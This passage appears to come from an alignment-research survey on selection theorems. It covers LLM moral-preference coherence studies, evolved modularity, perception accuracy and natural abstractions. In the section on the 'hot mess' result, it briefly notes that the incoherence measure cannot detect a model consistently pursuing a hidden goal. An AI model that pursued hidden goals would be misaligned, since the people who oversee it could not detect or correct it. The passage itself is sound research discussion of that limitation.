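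Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in both orders made 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking. Random answers would do so about 0.24% of the time, so the answers clearly had some structure. But the model gave the answer that fitted the ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only 8 sets. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistent choices in 26 of 30 comparisons. Fitting a single ranking is therefore less impressive than it looks. If the questions list the principles in a fixed sequence, a model that always favours the first option will fit a ranking perfectly, and that ranking will reverse when the sequence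 does.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking. For three of them, it matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| theft worse than lying | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| lying worse than betrayal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
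| betrayal worse than theft | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Each set forms a cycle, but when the sets are averaged, theft ranks worst and the other two tie. The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* likewise comes from averaging over orders and repetitions, while a user gets only one answer. Wasson's team tested the models without letting them reason first, and reasoning might make their answers more stable.

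### One ranking or several

The inconsistency might come from noise around one ranking, or from several rankings in the same model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, derived a test to distinguish them. Suppose a model usually picks A over B and B over C. If it has one ranking plus independent noise, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Seven open models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

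A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better. If a model follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each a third of the time, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A each two thirds of the time. In Ana and Ben's household, a veto prevents such cycles, but a model that picks a ranking at random for each question can lose money to a patient dealer.

Different rankings may not reflect different values, though Chawla and colleagues suggest that models have plural preferences. It took nearly five rankings to explain one model's (OLMo 3 7B's) answers about which of two cities has more people. That question has a correct answer, so at least some of these rankings probably reflect different mistakes. Wasson and colleagues also tested for mixtures, and found that only 13 of their 60 sets fitted a mixture.

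### The "hot mess" result

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures something different from the coherence found to grow with scale, so its results only seem to contradict that finding. It divides a model's errors on a task into bias (consistent mistakes) and variance (mistakes that change from one attempt to the next), and measures incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

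In science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions there was a weak trend toward less coherence.

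A model can become more incoherent in this sense while becoming more reliable. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is bias and 0.02 is variance, and a larger model has 0.02 of each. The larger model has less than half the total error, but its incoherence is 50%, compared with 20% for the small model. Neither total error nor incoherence in this sense measures whether a model's preferences form cycles.

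The study does bear on a related question, whether capable systems pursue a stable goal over many steps. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to get there reliably. But the measure requires a known right answer, so it can't detect a model that consistently pursues a hidden goal. The study's language models also date from 2025, and current agents complete much longer tasks.

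### What a failed test can mean

Weak selection may explain these failures, which don't refute the theorems. A language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another, and its training rarely includes anyone who exploits its cyclic preferences. Likewise, few people ever meet a dealer like Ana's.

The experimenters may also have made a wrong assumption about the chooser. Ana and Ben's household would fail a test for a single utility function, although nobody can exploit it. The classical theory is about one agent with explicit budgets, but budget tests of language models have to treat a prompt as a budget and the generated text as a purchase, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes.

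Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the selection pressure. They might train copies of one model to trade and, in half of the markets, add a program that looks for cycles and exploits them. If cycles disappeared only in those markets, weak selection would be a good explanation for the earlier failures. If the traders stopped losing money but still didn't fit a single utility function, Wentworth's subagents would seem to describe them better. If the cycles persisted despite costing money, the assumption most likely to be wrong would be that training can find the better strategy.

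## What does simulated evolution select for?

With small simulated creatures, researchers can compare the effects of different selection pressures over many runs on ordinary computers. Few could afford to train a large language model fifty times under each of two selection pressures. In a typical simulation, a program generates a thousand random neural networks and scores each one on a task. Networks with higher scores leave more copies, each with small random mutations, and the cycle repeats for thousands of generations. The experimenters wrote the environment and the scoring rule, so they know exactly what both contain. They can also examine every ancestor and rerun the simulation from a new random start.

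Researchers have used such simulations to study whether selection produces agents with separate internal parts, and whether it produces agents that perceive the world accurately.

### Measuring modularity

A system is modular if its components form groups, with many interactions within each group and few between groups. Animals, for example, have a heart and a liver instead of one organ that does both jobs. In *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth pointed out that simulated evolution mostly produces designs that aren't modular, and asked what biological evolution does differently. The answer matters for structural selection theorems, because if an agent's goals, world model and planning weren't modular, there would be no separate part to inspect or change.

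Most studies measure modularity with a score called Q, which treats a system as a network of nodes and links. For any division of the nodes into groups,

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the total number of links, l is the number of links inside a group, and d is the number of link ends at the group's nodes, so a link inside the group counts twice toward d. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if we rewired the network at random but kept each node's number of links. The network's score is the highest Q of any division into groups. Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in all, and splitting them at that link gives a Q of 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36.

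A ring of six nodes with one link across the middle also has seven links. It has no obvious parts, but its best division still scores about 0.12. A positive Q therefore means little without a null baseline, and some researchers rescale it against the average score of random networks.

Q also doesn't measure what passes along the links. Two links whose effects always cancel out count as much as two that carry vital signals. In many modern networks, nearly every unit is linked to every unit in the next layer, so researchers must first choose a way to turn the link strengths into a simpler graph, and different methods can give different results. Daniel Filan, who worked on one study that found modularity in trained networks, reported that the effect was no greater than chance when the team used a different measure.

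Measuring how much information the parts share instead is also flawed, because two parts that never communicate will still share a lot of information if both receive the same input.

### Changing goals

Kashtan and Alon (2005) proposed that organisms are modular because their goals keep changing while the subgoals stay the same. They evolved circuits of logic gates with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was to report whether X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W. The other replaced "and" with "or". With a fixed goal, evolution produced non-modular circuits. When the goal switched every 20 generations, it produced circuits with one part that compared X with Y, another that compared Z with W, and a small final part that combined the two results.

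They found the same with small neural networks whose input was a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects. The goal switched between reporting whether both sides had an object and reporting whether at least one did.

After each switch, a modular network has to change only its final part. If that part contains a tenth of the network's parameters, evolution has far fewer combinations of changes to search through. In a tangled network, a mutation that corrects one answer is likely to spoil others. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. The model may also explain why evolution can be much faster when goals change in this way than when they stay fixed.

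### Costly connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested an explanation for modularity that doesn't need a changing environment. Connections in a brain take material to build and energy to run, and long ones cause delays. Selection might therefore favour networks with few, short connections, and modularity might be a by-product.

"The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity" (Clune et al., 2013) used the retina task with the fixed goal of detecting objects on both sides of the retina. In 50 runs, networks were selected for performance alone. In another 50, they were also selected for a low connection cost, although this cost affected only about a quarter of the selection decisions. After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score (Q) was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it.

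Networks with a low connection penalty tend to have a higher Q even if they are random and do nothing useful, so the functions of the parts are more important evidence than Q. In 56% of the runs with a penalty, the best division of the network put the left-hand and right-hand pixels in different groups. In 39%, one node gave the correct answer for the left side and another gave it for the right side. Neither happened in any run without the penalty.

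The networks that evolved with a penalty on connections also adapted faster to a new goal. Clune and colleagues took networks that performed perfectly and changed the goal from "both sides" to "either side". The median network took 3 generations to adapt if it had evolved with the penalty, and 65 if it had not. For the opposite change, the medians were 12 and about 220 generations.

The team then searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity, and found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range. Selection for performance alone therefore would not favour a modular design. Wentworth described this gap between behaviour and structure, and it appears even in networks with at most 23 nodes.

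The search also shows how hard it can be to run one of Shimi's tests, which was to draw parameter settings at random and keep those that solve the task. Clune and colleagues drew more than two billion random networks, and all performed badly. They had to use a different evolutionary search, which rewarded networks for being unlike those it had already found.

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the result from modules to hierarchies of modules. Its networks became both modular and hierarchical with a connection cost, but without one they didn't become hierarchical even when the task was.

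Both explanations of modularity could be right, and there is some evidence from nature for each. Bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, as we'd expect from the first. The best evidence that organisms keep connections short comes from blood vessels and nervous systems. It's less clear that extra connections are a disadvantage in gene networks, which are also modular.

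### A failed replication

In 2022, McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery began looking for selection theorems about modularity at AI Safety Camp, a research programme where Wentworth mentored them. They first tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment, but their networks were not modular, whether the goal was fixed or kept switching. Varying the mutation rate, the population size and the method of choosing parents did not change this.

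The team used a simpler method of choosing parents than the original and hadn't yet tried the logic circuits, so this wasn't an exact replication. But if switching goals explains modularity across biology, the effect shouldn't depend on such details. However, Clune's team had also tried switching goals on the retina task, and did get modular networks if the goals changed fast enough. So the effect is probably real in some simulations, but fragile.

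McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery suggested that repeatedly switching between the same two goals may select for networks fine-tuned to that one switch. A non-modular network might happen to need only one changed connection to go from the "both sides" goal to the "either side" goal, and no modular network could do better. Modular networks should cope well with many different changes, including unfamiliar ones, but the experiment didn't reward that. The team also acknowledged a simpler possibility, that their search couldn't find the modular designs.

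They went on to propose ten experiments, and the most informative would test the fine-tuning explanation. A network is given two handwritten digits and has to output *a* times the first plus *b* times the second. During training, the experimenters keep changing *a* and *b* to values they haven't used before, without giving these values to the network. Because no switch repeats, the network can't fine-tune itself to one, but it always benefits from reading each digit separately. If networks became modular under these conditions, but not when *a* and *b* alternated between the same two pairs of values, fine-tuning would be a good explanation of the failed replication. If networks didn't become modular in either case, Kashtan and Alon's idea would look doubtful, at least for networks trained by gradient descent.

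Another of the ten experiments would apply all the competing measures of modularity to the same simple network. This experiment should probably come first, since the results of the others depend on which measure is right.

The team's early results on the retina task suggested that modular solutions tend to be broad optima, the kind that Wentworth expects selection to find.

### Mutations, noise and other causes

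The effect of changing goals may depend on how mutations work. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals lead to modular structure if each mutation multiplies the strength of a connection by a random number, but not if it adds one. Doubling a connection strength of 0.01 gives only 0.02, while adding 0.5 makes the connection strong at once. Under multiplication, weak connections therefore tend to stay weak, and connections that are almost absent gradually accumulate in the population. The paper describes multiplication as the more realistic model of biological mutations.

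Two simulations with the same selection criterion can produce different structures because their mechanisms differ. A theorem that predicted structure from the criterion alone would be wrong about at least one of them.

Simulations of gene networks have given mixed results. In work by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, networks became more modular when they had to produce two partly overlapping patterns of gene activity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulations of hosts and parasites in which the target pattern instead alternated. Modularity didn't increase for any combination of parameters, or in a variant where only half the genes affected the contest between host and parasite.

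Some factors seem to strengthen other causes of modularity. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* simulated gene networks that evolved towards one pattern of activity for 2,000 generations and then towards two patterns for another 8,000. Modularity rose more after the second pattern was added if the networks had few connections, or if random disturbances often changed their starting state. A disturbance can expose a harmful link between two modules that would otherwise stay hidden.

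### What competence at separate tasks requires

Nayebi has proved a result about modularity that doesn't depend on the selection mechanism. It extends the theorem that a competent agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for opposite bets.

Now suppose the bets fall into separate blocks, such as bets about the weather and bets about machinery. Nayebi's corollary limits how often the agent can confuse histories within each block. If a block makes up a share p of all bets, and the agent's average regret over all blocks is δ, then

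confusion within the block ≤ 2δ / (p × c)

Here "confusion" is the share of random draws from the block in which the agent's memory is the same but the right bets are clearly opposite. The number c depends on what counts as clear, and is about 0.67 if the right bet must win at least 75% of the time.

When average regret is 0.04, the limit is 12% in the original theorem and 24% for a block that makes up half of all bets. For a block that makes up a tenth, the formula gives 120%, which is no limit, so an agent can do well on average and know nothing about a rare kind of task.

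Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't predict modular wiring. The proof treats the memory as a single object and requires only that it contain the distinctions each block needs. A memory that stored the weather and the machinery in a single code that mixed them would satisfy it. Clune's networks that evolved without a connection cost answered a median of 98% of patterns correctly, so they must have used information about both sides of the retina, yet none kept the two sides separate. In discussing the results, Nayebi also expects modular specialisation to emerge across architectures as agents become more capable. The corollary doesn't support this without some added pressure, such as a cost for connections.

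A second corollary suggests that agents with memory may not need modules to cope with changing goals. It concerns agents that face several regimes, such as periods with different goals. If the latest observation doesn't reveal the current regime, and the same bet is clearly right in one regime and clearly wrong in another, a competent agent must track the regime in its memory. The retina networks had no memory, so the population had to evolve again after every change of goal. An agent that could remember the current goal might switch its behaviour immediately, which would reduce the advantage of a modular design.

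Modularity has also been found in networks trained by more conventional methods. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews studies in which training on several tasks at once promoted modularity in image networks and in recurrent networks, which have a form of memory. Salatiello suggests that Kashtan and Alon's result may explain this. Other studies in the review found that networks became modular when training favoured short connections. These findings make it less likely that either effect is a quirk of simulated evolution. But learning several tasks at once isn't the same as switching between goals, so the multitask studies don't settle why the 2022 replication failed.

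### Does fitness beat truth?

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, and several colleagues have argued that evolution favours perceptions that are useful and mostly inaccurate. This contradicts the intuitive assumption that an animal with accurate perception will outcompete one without it. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a file appears as an icon in a folder. The icon is useful because it hides what is happening on the disk.

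Prakash, Stephens and colleagues set out a mathematical version of the argument in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. Two animals take turns choosing a territory. They have the same senses, which give imperfect information about how much of some resource each territory contains. An animal with the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of each territory and picks the territory where that state would give the highest payoff. An animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy picks the territory with the highest expected payoff.

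Suppose the resource is water, and too much is as bad as too little. A green valley has a 40% chance of containing the ideal amount, which is worth 10 points, a 30% chance of drought and a 30% chance of flooding, both worth nothing. A brown valley certainly contains slightly less than the ideal amount, which is worth 6 points. The Truth animal concludes that the ideal amount is the most likely outcome in the green valley, so it goes there and gets 4 points on average. The Fitness-only animal chooses the brown valley and gets 6.

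The theorem shows that the Fitness-only strategy consistently does better, and that its advantage grows with the number of possible perceptions. In standard mathematical models of evolution, a strategy that does better against every opponent eventually takes over the population.

This is correct, but it's a weak argument against accurate perception. A strategy that maximises expected payoff will always have an expected payoff at least as high as any other strategy with the same information. The Truth animal loses because it considers only the most probable state. An animal that tracked the correct probabilities of all three possibilities in the green valley would know more of the truth and would choose the brown valley too. The regulator in Wentworth's repaired theorem keeps exactly these probabilities.

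Prakash and colleagues even define the Fitness-only strategy in terms of the probabilities of the world's states, which it uses to calculate expected payoffs. Their best reply would be that evolution could do this calculation once and for all. If the payoffs never change, an animal needs only a rule like "brown beats green", not the probabilities behind it. Like the lookup table for a warehouse robot, the rule works without a model as long as the task stays the same.

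### Frogs with more than one goal

Hoffman's simulations test a different claim, because in them the senses themselves evolve. Suppose a frog lays its eggs in pools whose salinity can be anywhere from 0 to 100. The eggs do best at 50, and equally badly at 20 and 80. The frog has only four possible perceptions of salinity. If its perception is accurate, each one covers a quarter of the scale, so the frog can't tell a nearly ideal pool at 49 from a poor one at 26. A frog whose perception is tuned to fitness uses one perception for pools close to 50 and the others for pools further from it in either direction. This frog sees 20 and 80 as the same, and chooses better pools.

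Hoffman, Singh and Mark's *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* discusses evolutionary games and simulations in which creatures like the second frog can drive creatures with accurate perception to extinction. The limit on perceptions matters because an accurate frog with a separate perception for every level of salinity could learn the value of each one and choose just as well.

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) accept that selection acts only on fitness. But they point out that most animals have many goals, and that perception doesn't change much from one goal to the next. A stick looks the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it.

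Suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. If it sees salinities of 20 and 80 as the same, it can't tell which pool is more likely to have good food. A frog that could recognise only very fresh water would eat well but couldn't find a good place for its eggs. To do both, it has to distinguish low, medium and high salinity, which is close to seeing the scale as it is. In simulations, Berke's team found that the difference between perception tuned to fitness and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

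The two sides reach different conclusions mainly because one holds the goal fixed and the other doesn't. In Prakash's general definition, fitness depends on the animal's state and on what it's doing, such as whether it's hungry or looking for a mate, but the theorem holds both fixed. In an earlier paper, Hoffman and Singh mentioned that animals may have several goals, but they saw no principled reason why this should make perception accurate and left the question open.

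Berke and colleagues argue that even if an animal evolved to perceive the average usefulness of things across all its goals, those averages wouldn't help it at the moment of choice. A hungry person can't tell from an apple's average value whether it's ripe, nor can a frightened person tell whether it's hard enough to throw.

The reply to Hoffman also depends on perception being inflexible. If the frog's eyes worked one way when it was hungry and another way when it was ready to lay eggs, it could have two sets of perceptions, each tuned to one goal, and neither would have to be accurate. The goals must also require different distinctions. If a hundred goals all depended only on how far the salinity was from 50, 20 and 80 would still look the same to the frog.

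Another condition is probably that neighbouring levels of salinity usually have similar payoffs, as they do when payoffs change smoothly. A frog with few perceptions has to group some levels together, and grouping neighbours works well if their payoffs are similar. If payoffs varied randomly from one level to the next, even a frog with many goals would gain nothing from perceptions that followed the order of the scale.

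This fits Nayebi's theorems well, since more varied tasks test more distinctions. It also supports the convergence claim, but only for agents with many goals. Two species with many goals would both be pushed towards perceiving the structure of the world they share, but if each had a single, different goal, they could evolve perceptions with little in common.

These simulations cannot test some of Hoffman's claims. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* questions whether scientists can check human perception against the world. Scientists normally compare what people perceive with physical measurements, such as the intensity of a light. But they read their instruments with human senses and describe the results in human concepts, so a match might show only that two kinds of human observation agree. In a simulation, the experimenters know the true salinity because they wrote it into the program. They can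 therefore test whether evolution would produce accurate perception of it, but not whether salinity, space or time exist in our world as we perceive them.

### Measuring what evolved agents know

An agent might see accurately and still remember nothing, so studies of perception leave open whether evolution also produces internal models. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013) measured this directly. They defined representation as the information that an agent's internal state carries about the environment beyond what its sensors currently show:

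R = I(E; M | S)

Here E is the state of the environment, M is the agent's internal state, S is the state of its sensors, and I measures shared information in bits. Suppose an agent is tracking a falling block that is equally likely to be moving left or right, and a single glance doesn't show which. If the agent's internal state always records the direction correctly, R is 1 bit. If it's right 75% of the time, R is about 0.19 bits. A camera that only passes on its current image has an R of zero, however sharp the image is.

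Marstaller, Hintze and Adami evolved networks of artificial neurons and networks of simple probabilistic logic gates to sort objects into categories. R increased as the agents evolved. Agents also built up their representations within their lifetimes as they gathered information.

This is close to what Nayebi's theorem about memory predicts, which is that competent agents must remember things their sensors no longer show. The simulations also show that selection can produce such agents from random starting points, which the theorem doesn't establish. The same thing happened in two very different kinds of network, so it's unlikely to depend on the details of either.

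R has some of the weaknesses of a probe. The experimenters have to choose which facts about the environment to include in E, and an agent may carry information it never uses. One check would be to evolve the same networks on a version of the task where the sensors show everything relevant. If R rose just as much there, memory would be a by-product of something else, such as the growth of the networks, rather than a response to what the task requires.

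### Separating the environment from the selection pressure

If an experiment changes the environment and the selection pressure together, nobody can tell which caused the result. Clune and colleagues avoided this by also testing a version of the retina task without separate parts, in which networks had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Networks evolved with a penalty on connections were still more modular than those evolved without one, but less modular than on the original task. Penalizing connections therefore produces some modularity even when the task has no separate parts, and a task with separate parts adds more. Combining the penalty with switching goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

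They also ran two controls, which showed that the networks became modular because of selection against costly connections. Replacing the connection cost with a random number didn't have the same effect, so selecting for two things at once wasn't enough. Nor did networks become modular when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one.

Resolving the dispute over perception requires a similar experimental design. Experimenters could vary the number of goals, the number of possible perceptions, whether perception can change with the goal, and whether neighbouring levels have similar payoffs. If Berke's explanation is right, creatures whose perception can't change with the goal should evolve accurate perception when they have many different goals, but not when they have one. If accurate perception evolved equally often in both cases, the explanation would be wrong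 even though the creatures saw accurately.

A selection theorem about structure should also predict how often the expected structure fails to appear. In 44% of Clune's runs with a connection cost, the best division of the network didn't separate the two sides of the retina. It would help to know why. If the networks stopped improving before they solved the task, the search process was probably the cause. If they solved it perfectly at low connection cost without separating the two sides, then selecting for low connection cost would be a less reliable cause of modularity than the averages suggest.

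These failures are easy to miss because McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery described theirs in a forum post, and the failure with gene networks appears in a paper mainly about something else. Salatiello, discussing how modularity evolved, cites the successes of 2005 and 2013 but neither failure. Whether switching goals produces modules seems to depend on details of the simulation that researchers don't yet fully understand, but someone who read only about the successes would expect it to work reliably.

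## Is the information that matters at a distance really low-dimensional?

Abstractability is a claim about the world, so researchers can test it without training or evolving anything. They need a system they can simulate in detail, two parts of it that are far apart, and a way to count the variables in one part that help predict the other.

### Counting the variables

Call the two parts X and Y. A summary f(X) contains all the information in X that matters at Y if

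P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

In other words, someone who knows only the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows every detail of X. The dimension of this information is the number of variables in the smallest such summary. The definition has to restrict which summaries count, because anyone can pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. In practice, researchers allow only smooth or linear ones.

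The main obstacle is the calculation. The brute-force method averages over every possible state of everything between X and Y. Even writing down the answer can be impossible. If each of 100 patches of wood in a chair has ten possible states, a full table of their probabilities has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth made this problem the focus of the project's first six months.

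### A random network

In April 2021 Wentworth simulated a network of 50,000 variables scattered over a plane, each a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise. The calculation is easy in this case because the network is linear and the noise is Gaussian, so the covariance matrix between two regions contains all the information they share. This matrix is a table of how strongly each variable in one region varies with each variable in the other. Singular value decomposition breaks the table into pairs of matching patterns, one in each region, and gives each pair a strength called a singular value. The number of singular values above zero is the dimension of the shared information.

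Two distant regions had 109 and 129 variables. The four largest singular values were about 600,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001. Wentworth judged that at most seven singular values were more than rounding error, and probably only three. The information that the first region shared with another distant region also had about three dimensions, and at most eight. The two strongest patterns in the first region were almost the same in both cases, with correlations of about 0.996.

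A trivial way to summarise a region is to list the variables on its boundary, since all influence has to pass through them. But the summaries were much smaller than this list, and they didn't grow when Wentworth enlarged a region and its boundary.

This compression is roughly what one would expect from many steps of mixing. If one pattern keeps 90% of its strength at each step and another keeps 80%, the first is about 130,000 times stronger after 100 steps. So the result shows that distance can compress information in a simple world, but a different result was never very likely. Wentworth also tried networks with links between randomly chosen variables, where almost nothing is far from anything else, and expected them to abstract badly. Summaries in these networks still needed only 10 or 12 variables, although the summaries for different targets often failed to match. Since the number was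 fairly small even without much distance, finding a small number isn't a severe test of whether distance causes the compression.

The simulation also can't show whether the summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

### Nudging simulated objects

Wentworth therefore proposed a more physical test that simulates realistic objects as collections of small pieces and calculates how much a slight change in each piece's starting state would change every piece's final position and momentum. The table of these sensitivities is called the Jacobian. If abstractability holds, a few patterns should account for nearly all of the Jacobian, and Wentworth hypothesised that each pattern would correspond to one recognisable object.

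Suppose two trains stand on separate frictionless tracks, each with 100 equal carriages joined by springy couplings. If someone pushes one carriage forward by a millimetre and lets go, the couplings absorb the vibration and the whole train settles 0.01 mm further forward. The Jacobian for the carriages' positions is a 200 by 200 table with 0.01 wherever both carriages belong to the same train and 0 everywhere else. Only two of its singular values are above zero, so the 200 starting positions affect the later positions only through two numbers.

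But the test may still not identify the individual trains. Because both singular values equal 1, the decomposition isn't unique. One valid pair of patterns is the position of train A and the position of train B. Another is the sum of the two positions and the difference between them. A weak spring between two identical trains would favour the second pair. The Jacobian can therefore give the right number of variables without dividing the world into the objects people see.

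One reader of Wentworth's proposal built a simple version of the test and eventually simulated hundreds of particles for more than 1,000 steps. The sensitivities grew very large, even for an arrangement that looked stable. The reader had expected them, if anything, to shrink towards zero, and suspected that tiny residual movements were extremely sensitive to the starting state even though the visible objects barely moved. Wentworth also thought microscopic chaos was the most likely cause, though a programming error remained possible.

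In a chaotic system, small disturbances grow exponentially. If each step amplified a disturbance by only 1%, 1,000 steps would multiply it by about 21,000. Ranking patterns by how much the Jacobian amplifies them therefore puts the most unstable details first. Nobody could use these details for prediction, because the starting state can't be measured precisely enough. The energy of a gas, which remains predictable, would come far down the list.

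Wentworth hoped to handle chaos by treating small regions of a system's possible states as approximately linear. This failed because a chaotic system keeps returning close to earlier states by long, looping paths. The information it loses depends on those entire paths, but a linear approximation describes only a short stretch of one.

### A test with gravity

*A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* (Wentworth, 2023) avoided chaos by looking at a single moment. The published code scatters 500 particles in a cube and calculates their gravitational potential at 450 points in another cube nearby. It then calculates how a small movement of each particle would change the potential at each point.

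The particles have 1,500 coordinates in total. The singular values fell in steps. A handful of components gave the answer to within roughly 14%, and adding a few more barely reduced the error until there were enough to reach the next step down. After about 120 components, the remaining error was no larger than the computer's rounding error.

Newtonian physics explains the staircase. From far away, a cluster of particles acts like a single mass at its centre, whose position takes three numbers to specify. Closer up, the cluster's shape matters too. The first correction for shape takes five numbers, the next takes seven, and so on. The first ten groups, starting with the three numbers for position, contain 120 numbers, which is about where Wentworth's staircase ended.

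The leading variables are therefore ones that physicists already use, such as the centre of mass. But programmers have long used such summaries to speed up gravity calculations, as Wentworth pointed out, so the test mainly shows that the method works when the answer is known. Wentworth also warned that the method would fail for systems that change in discrete jumps and for chaotic systems, and that chaos probably causes much of the abstractability in the real world.

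### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's later work uses a definition that doesn't depend on small nudges. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the bias of a coin. A natural latent Λ over the parts X₁ and X₂ of a system meets two conditions, each with an error measured in bits:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, the parts tell us nothing more about each other. The error is the information they still share, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).
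- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), whichever is larger.

Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips and the last 500 as the two parts. If we knew the exact bias, learning the first half would not help us predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. We can estimate the bias from either half to within about 0.02, so redundancy holds approximately.

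We can't recover the exact bias from 500 flips, so we have to round it to measure the errors. Suppose all biases are equally likely at first, and we record only which of ten equal bands the bias falls in. Identifying the band takes 3.3 bits. After seeing one half of the flips, we are still uncertain about the band by about 0.4 bits on average, mostly because the bias is sometimes near the edge of a band. This is the redundancy error. The mediation error is the information the two halves still share once we know the band, which is about 0.6 bits because the band doesn't give the exact bias. Narrower bands would reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy error.

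Parity, which records whether the total number of heads is even or odd, is an even smaller summary, at one bit, but it isn't a natural one. If the coin is fair, then even after we see 999 of the flips, the parity is equally likely to be even or odd. Parity also fails mediation, because the two halves of a fair coin's flips are independent until we learn the overall parity, and then we can work out the parity of one half from the parity of the other.

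Whether redundancy holds also depends on how we divide the system into parts. If each of the 1,000 flips were its own part, redundancy would fail badly, because one flip gives very little information about the bias. *Natural Latents* therefore recommends grouping many observations into a few large parts.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both halves of the flips, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can calculate her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

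The "if" part holds because anything that can be recovered from each half alone is shared between them, and a mediator has to account for everything they share. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use the complete record of the first 500 flips as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since the two halves are trivially independent once we know the first exactly. Alice's latent therefore has to be recoverable from the first half alone and, by the same argument, from the second half alone, which is redundancy.

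If Bob keeps the whole record, he can work out Alice's estimate of the bias, but she can't reconstruct his record. Translation in both directions is guaranteed only if both latents are natural.

The theorem tolerates errors in the two conditions. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, there are two batches of 1,000 coin flips, and the latent is whether the first batch contains mostly heads. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about this latent. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

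The requirement that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions is stricter. In a comment on *Natural Latents*, one of its authors acknowledged that the theorem isn't robust if they agree only approximately, although a version for a different kind of idealised learner partly avoids this problem. Two real systems never make exactly the same predictions. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the translation is easy to compute.

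The theorem also doesn't guarantee that natural latents exist, or that they are small. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, then the whole of X₁ is a natural latent, however large it is. The theorem explains well what makes a concept translatable, but we still need evidence that the world is full of small concepts like this.

### Models with too many parameters

Some of the best evidence comes from scientists who weren't studying natural abstractions. Models in physics, biology, economics and engineering often have dozens of parameters, such as the reaction rates in a cell. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn and Abbott, 2021) reviews the finding that many combinations of these parameters can vary by factors of ten or more with little effect on the model's predictions. Researchers call these combinations "sloppy" and the few that strongly affect predictions "stiff".

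The Fisher information matrix measures how easily data could distinguish a model from one with slightly different parameters. Its largest eigenvalues correspond to stiff combinations of parameters and its smallest to sloppy ones.

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) found that this pattern develops in physics models over longer times and distances. One of its examples is diffusion. Suppose a molecule of ink can hop along a line once a second. Under one rule, it moves one step left or right with equal probability. Under another, it stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two steps left or right with equal probability. The rules give very different results after one second, but after 10,000 seconds both give almost the same bell curve, with a typical distance of 100 steps from the start. By then, the hopping rule affects the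 result only through a single number, the diffusion constant.

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) suggests that this is why people can understand a complex world, since simple theories of large-scale behaviour are hidden inside complicated small-scale processes. This idea is very close to abstractability, and the evidence for it covers many more fields than Wentworth's simulations.

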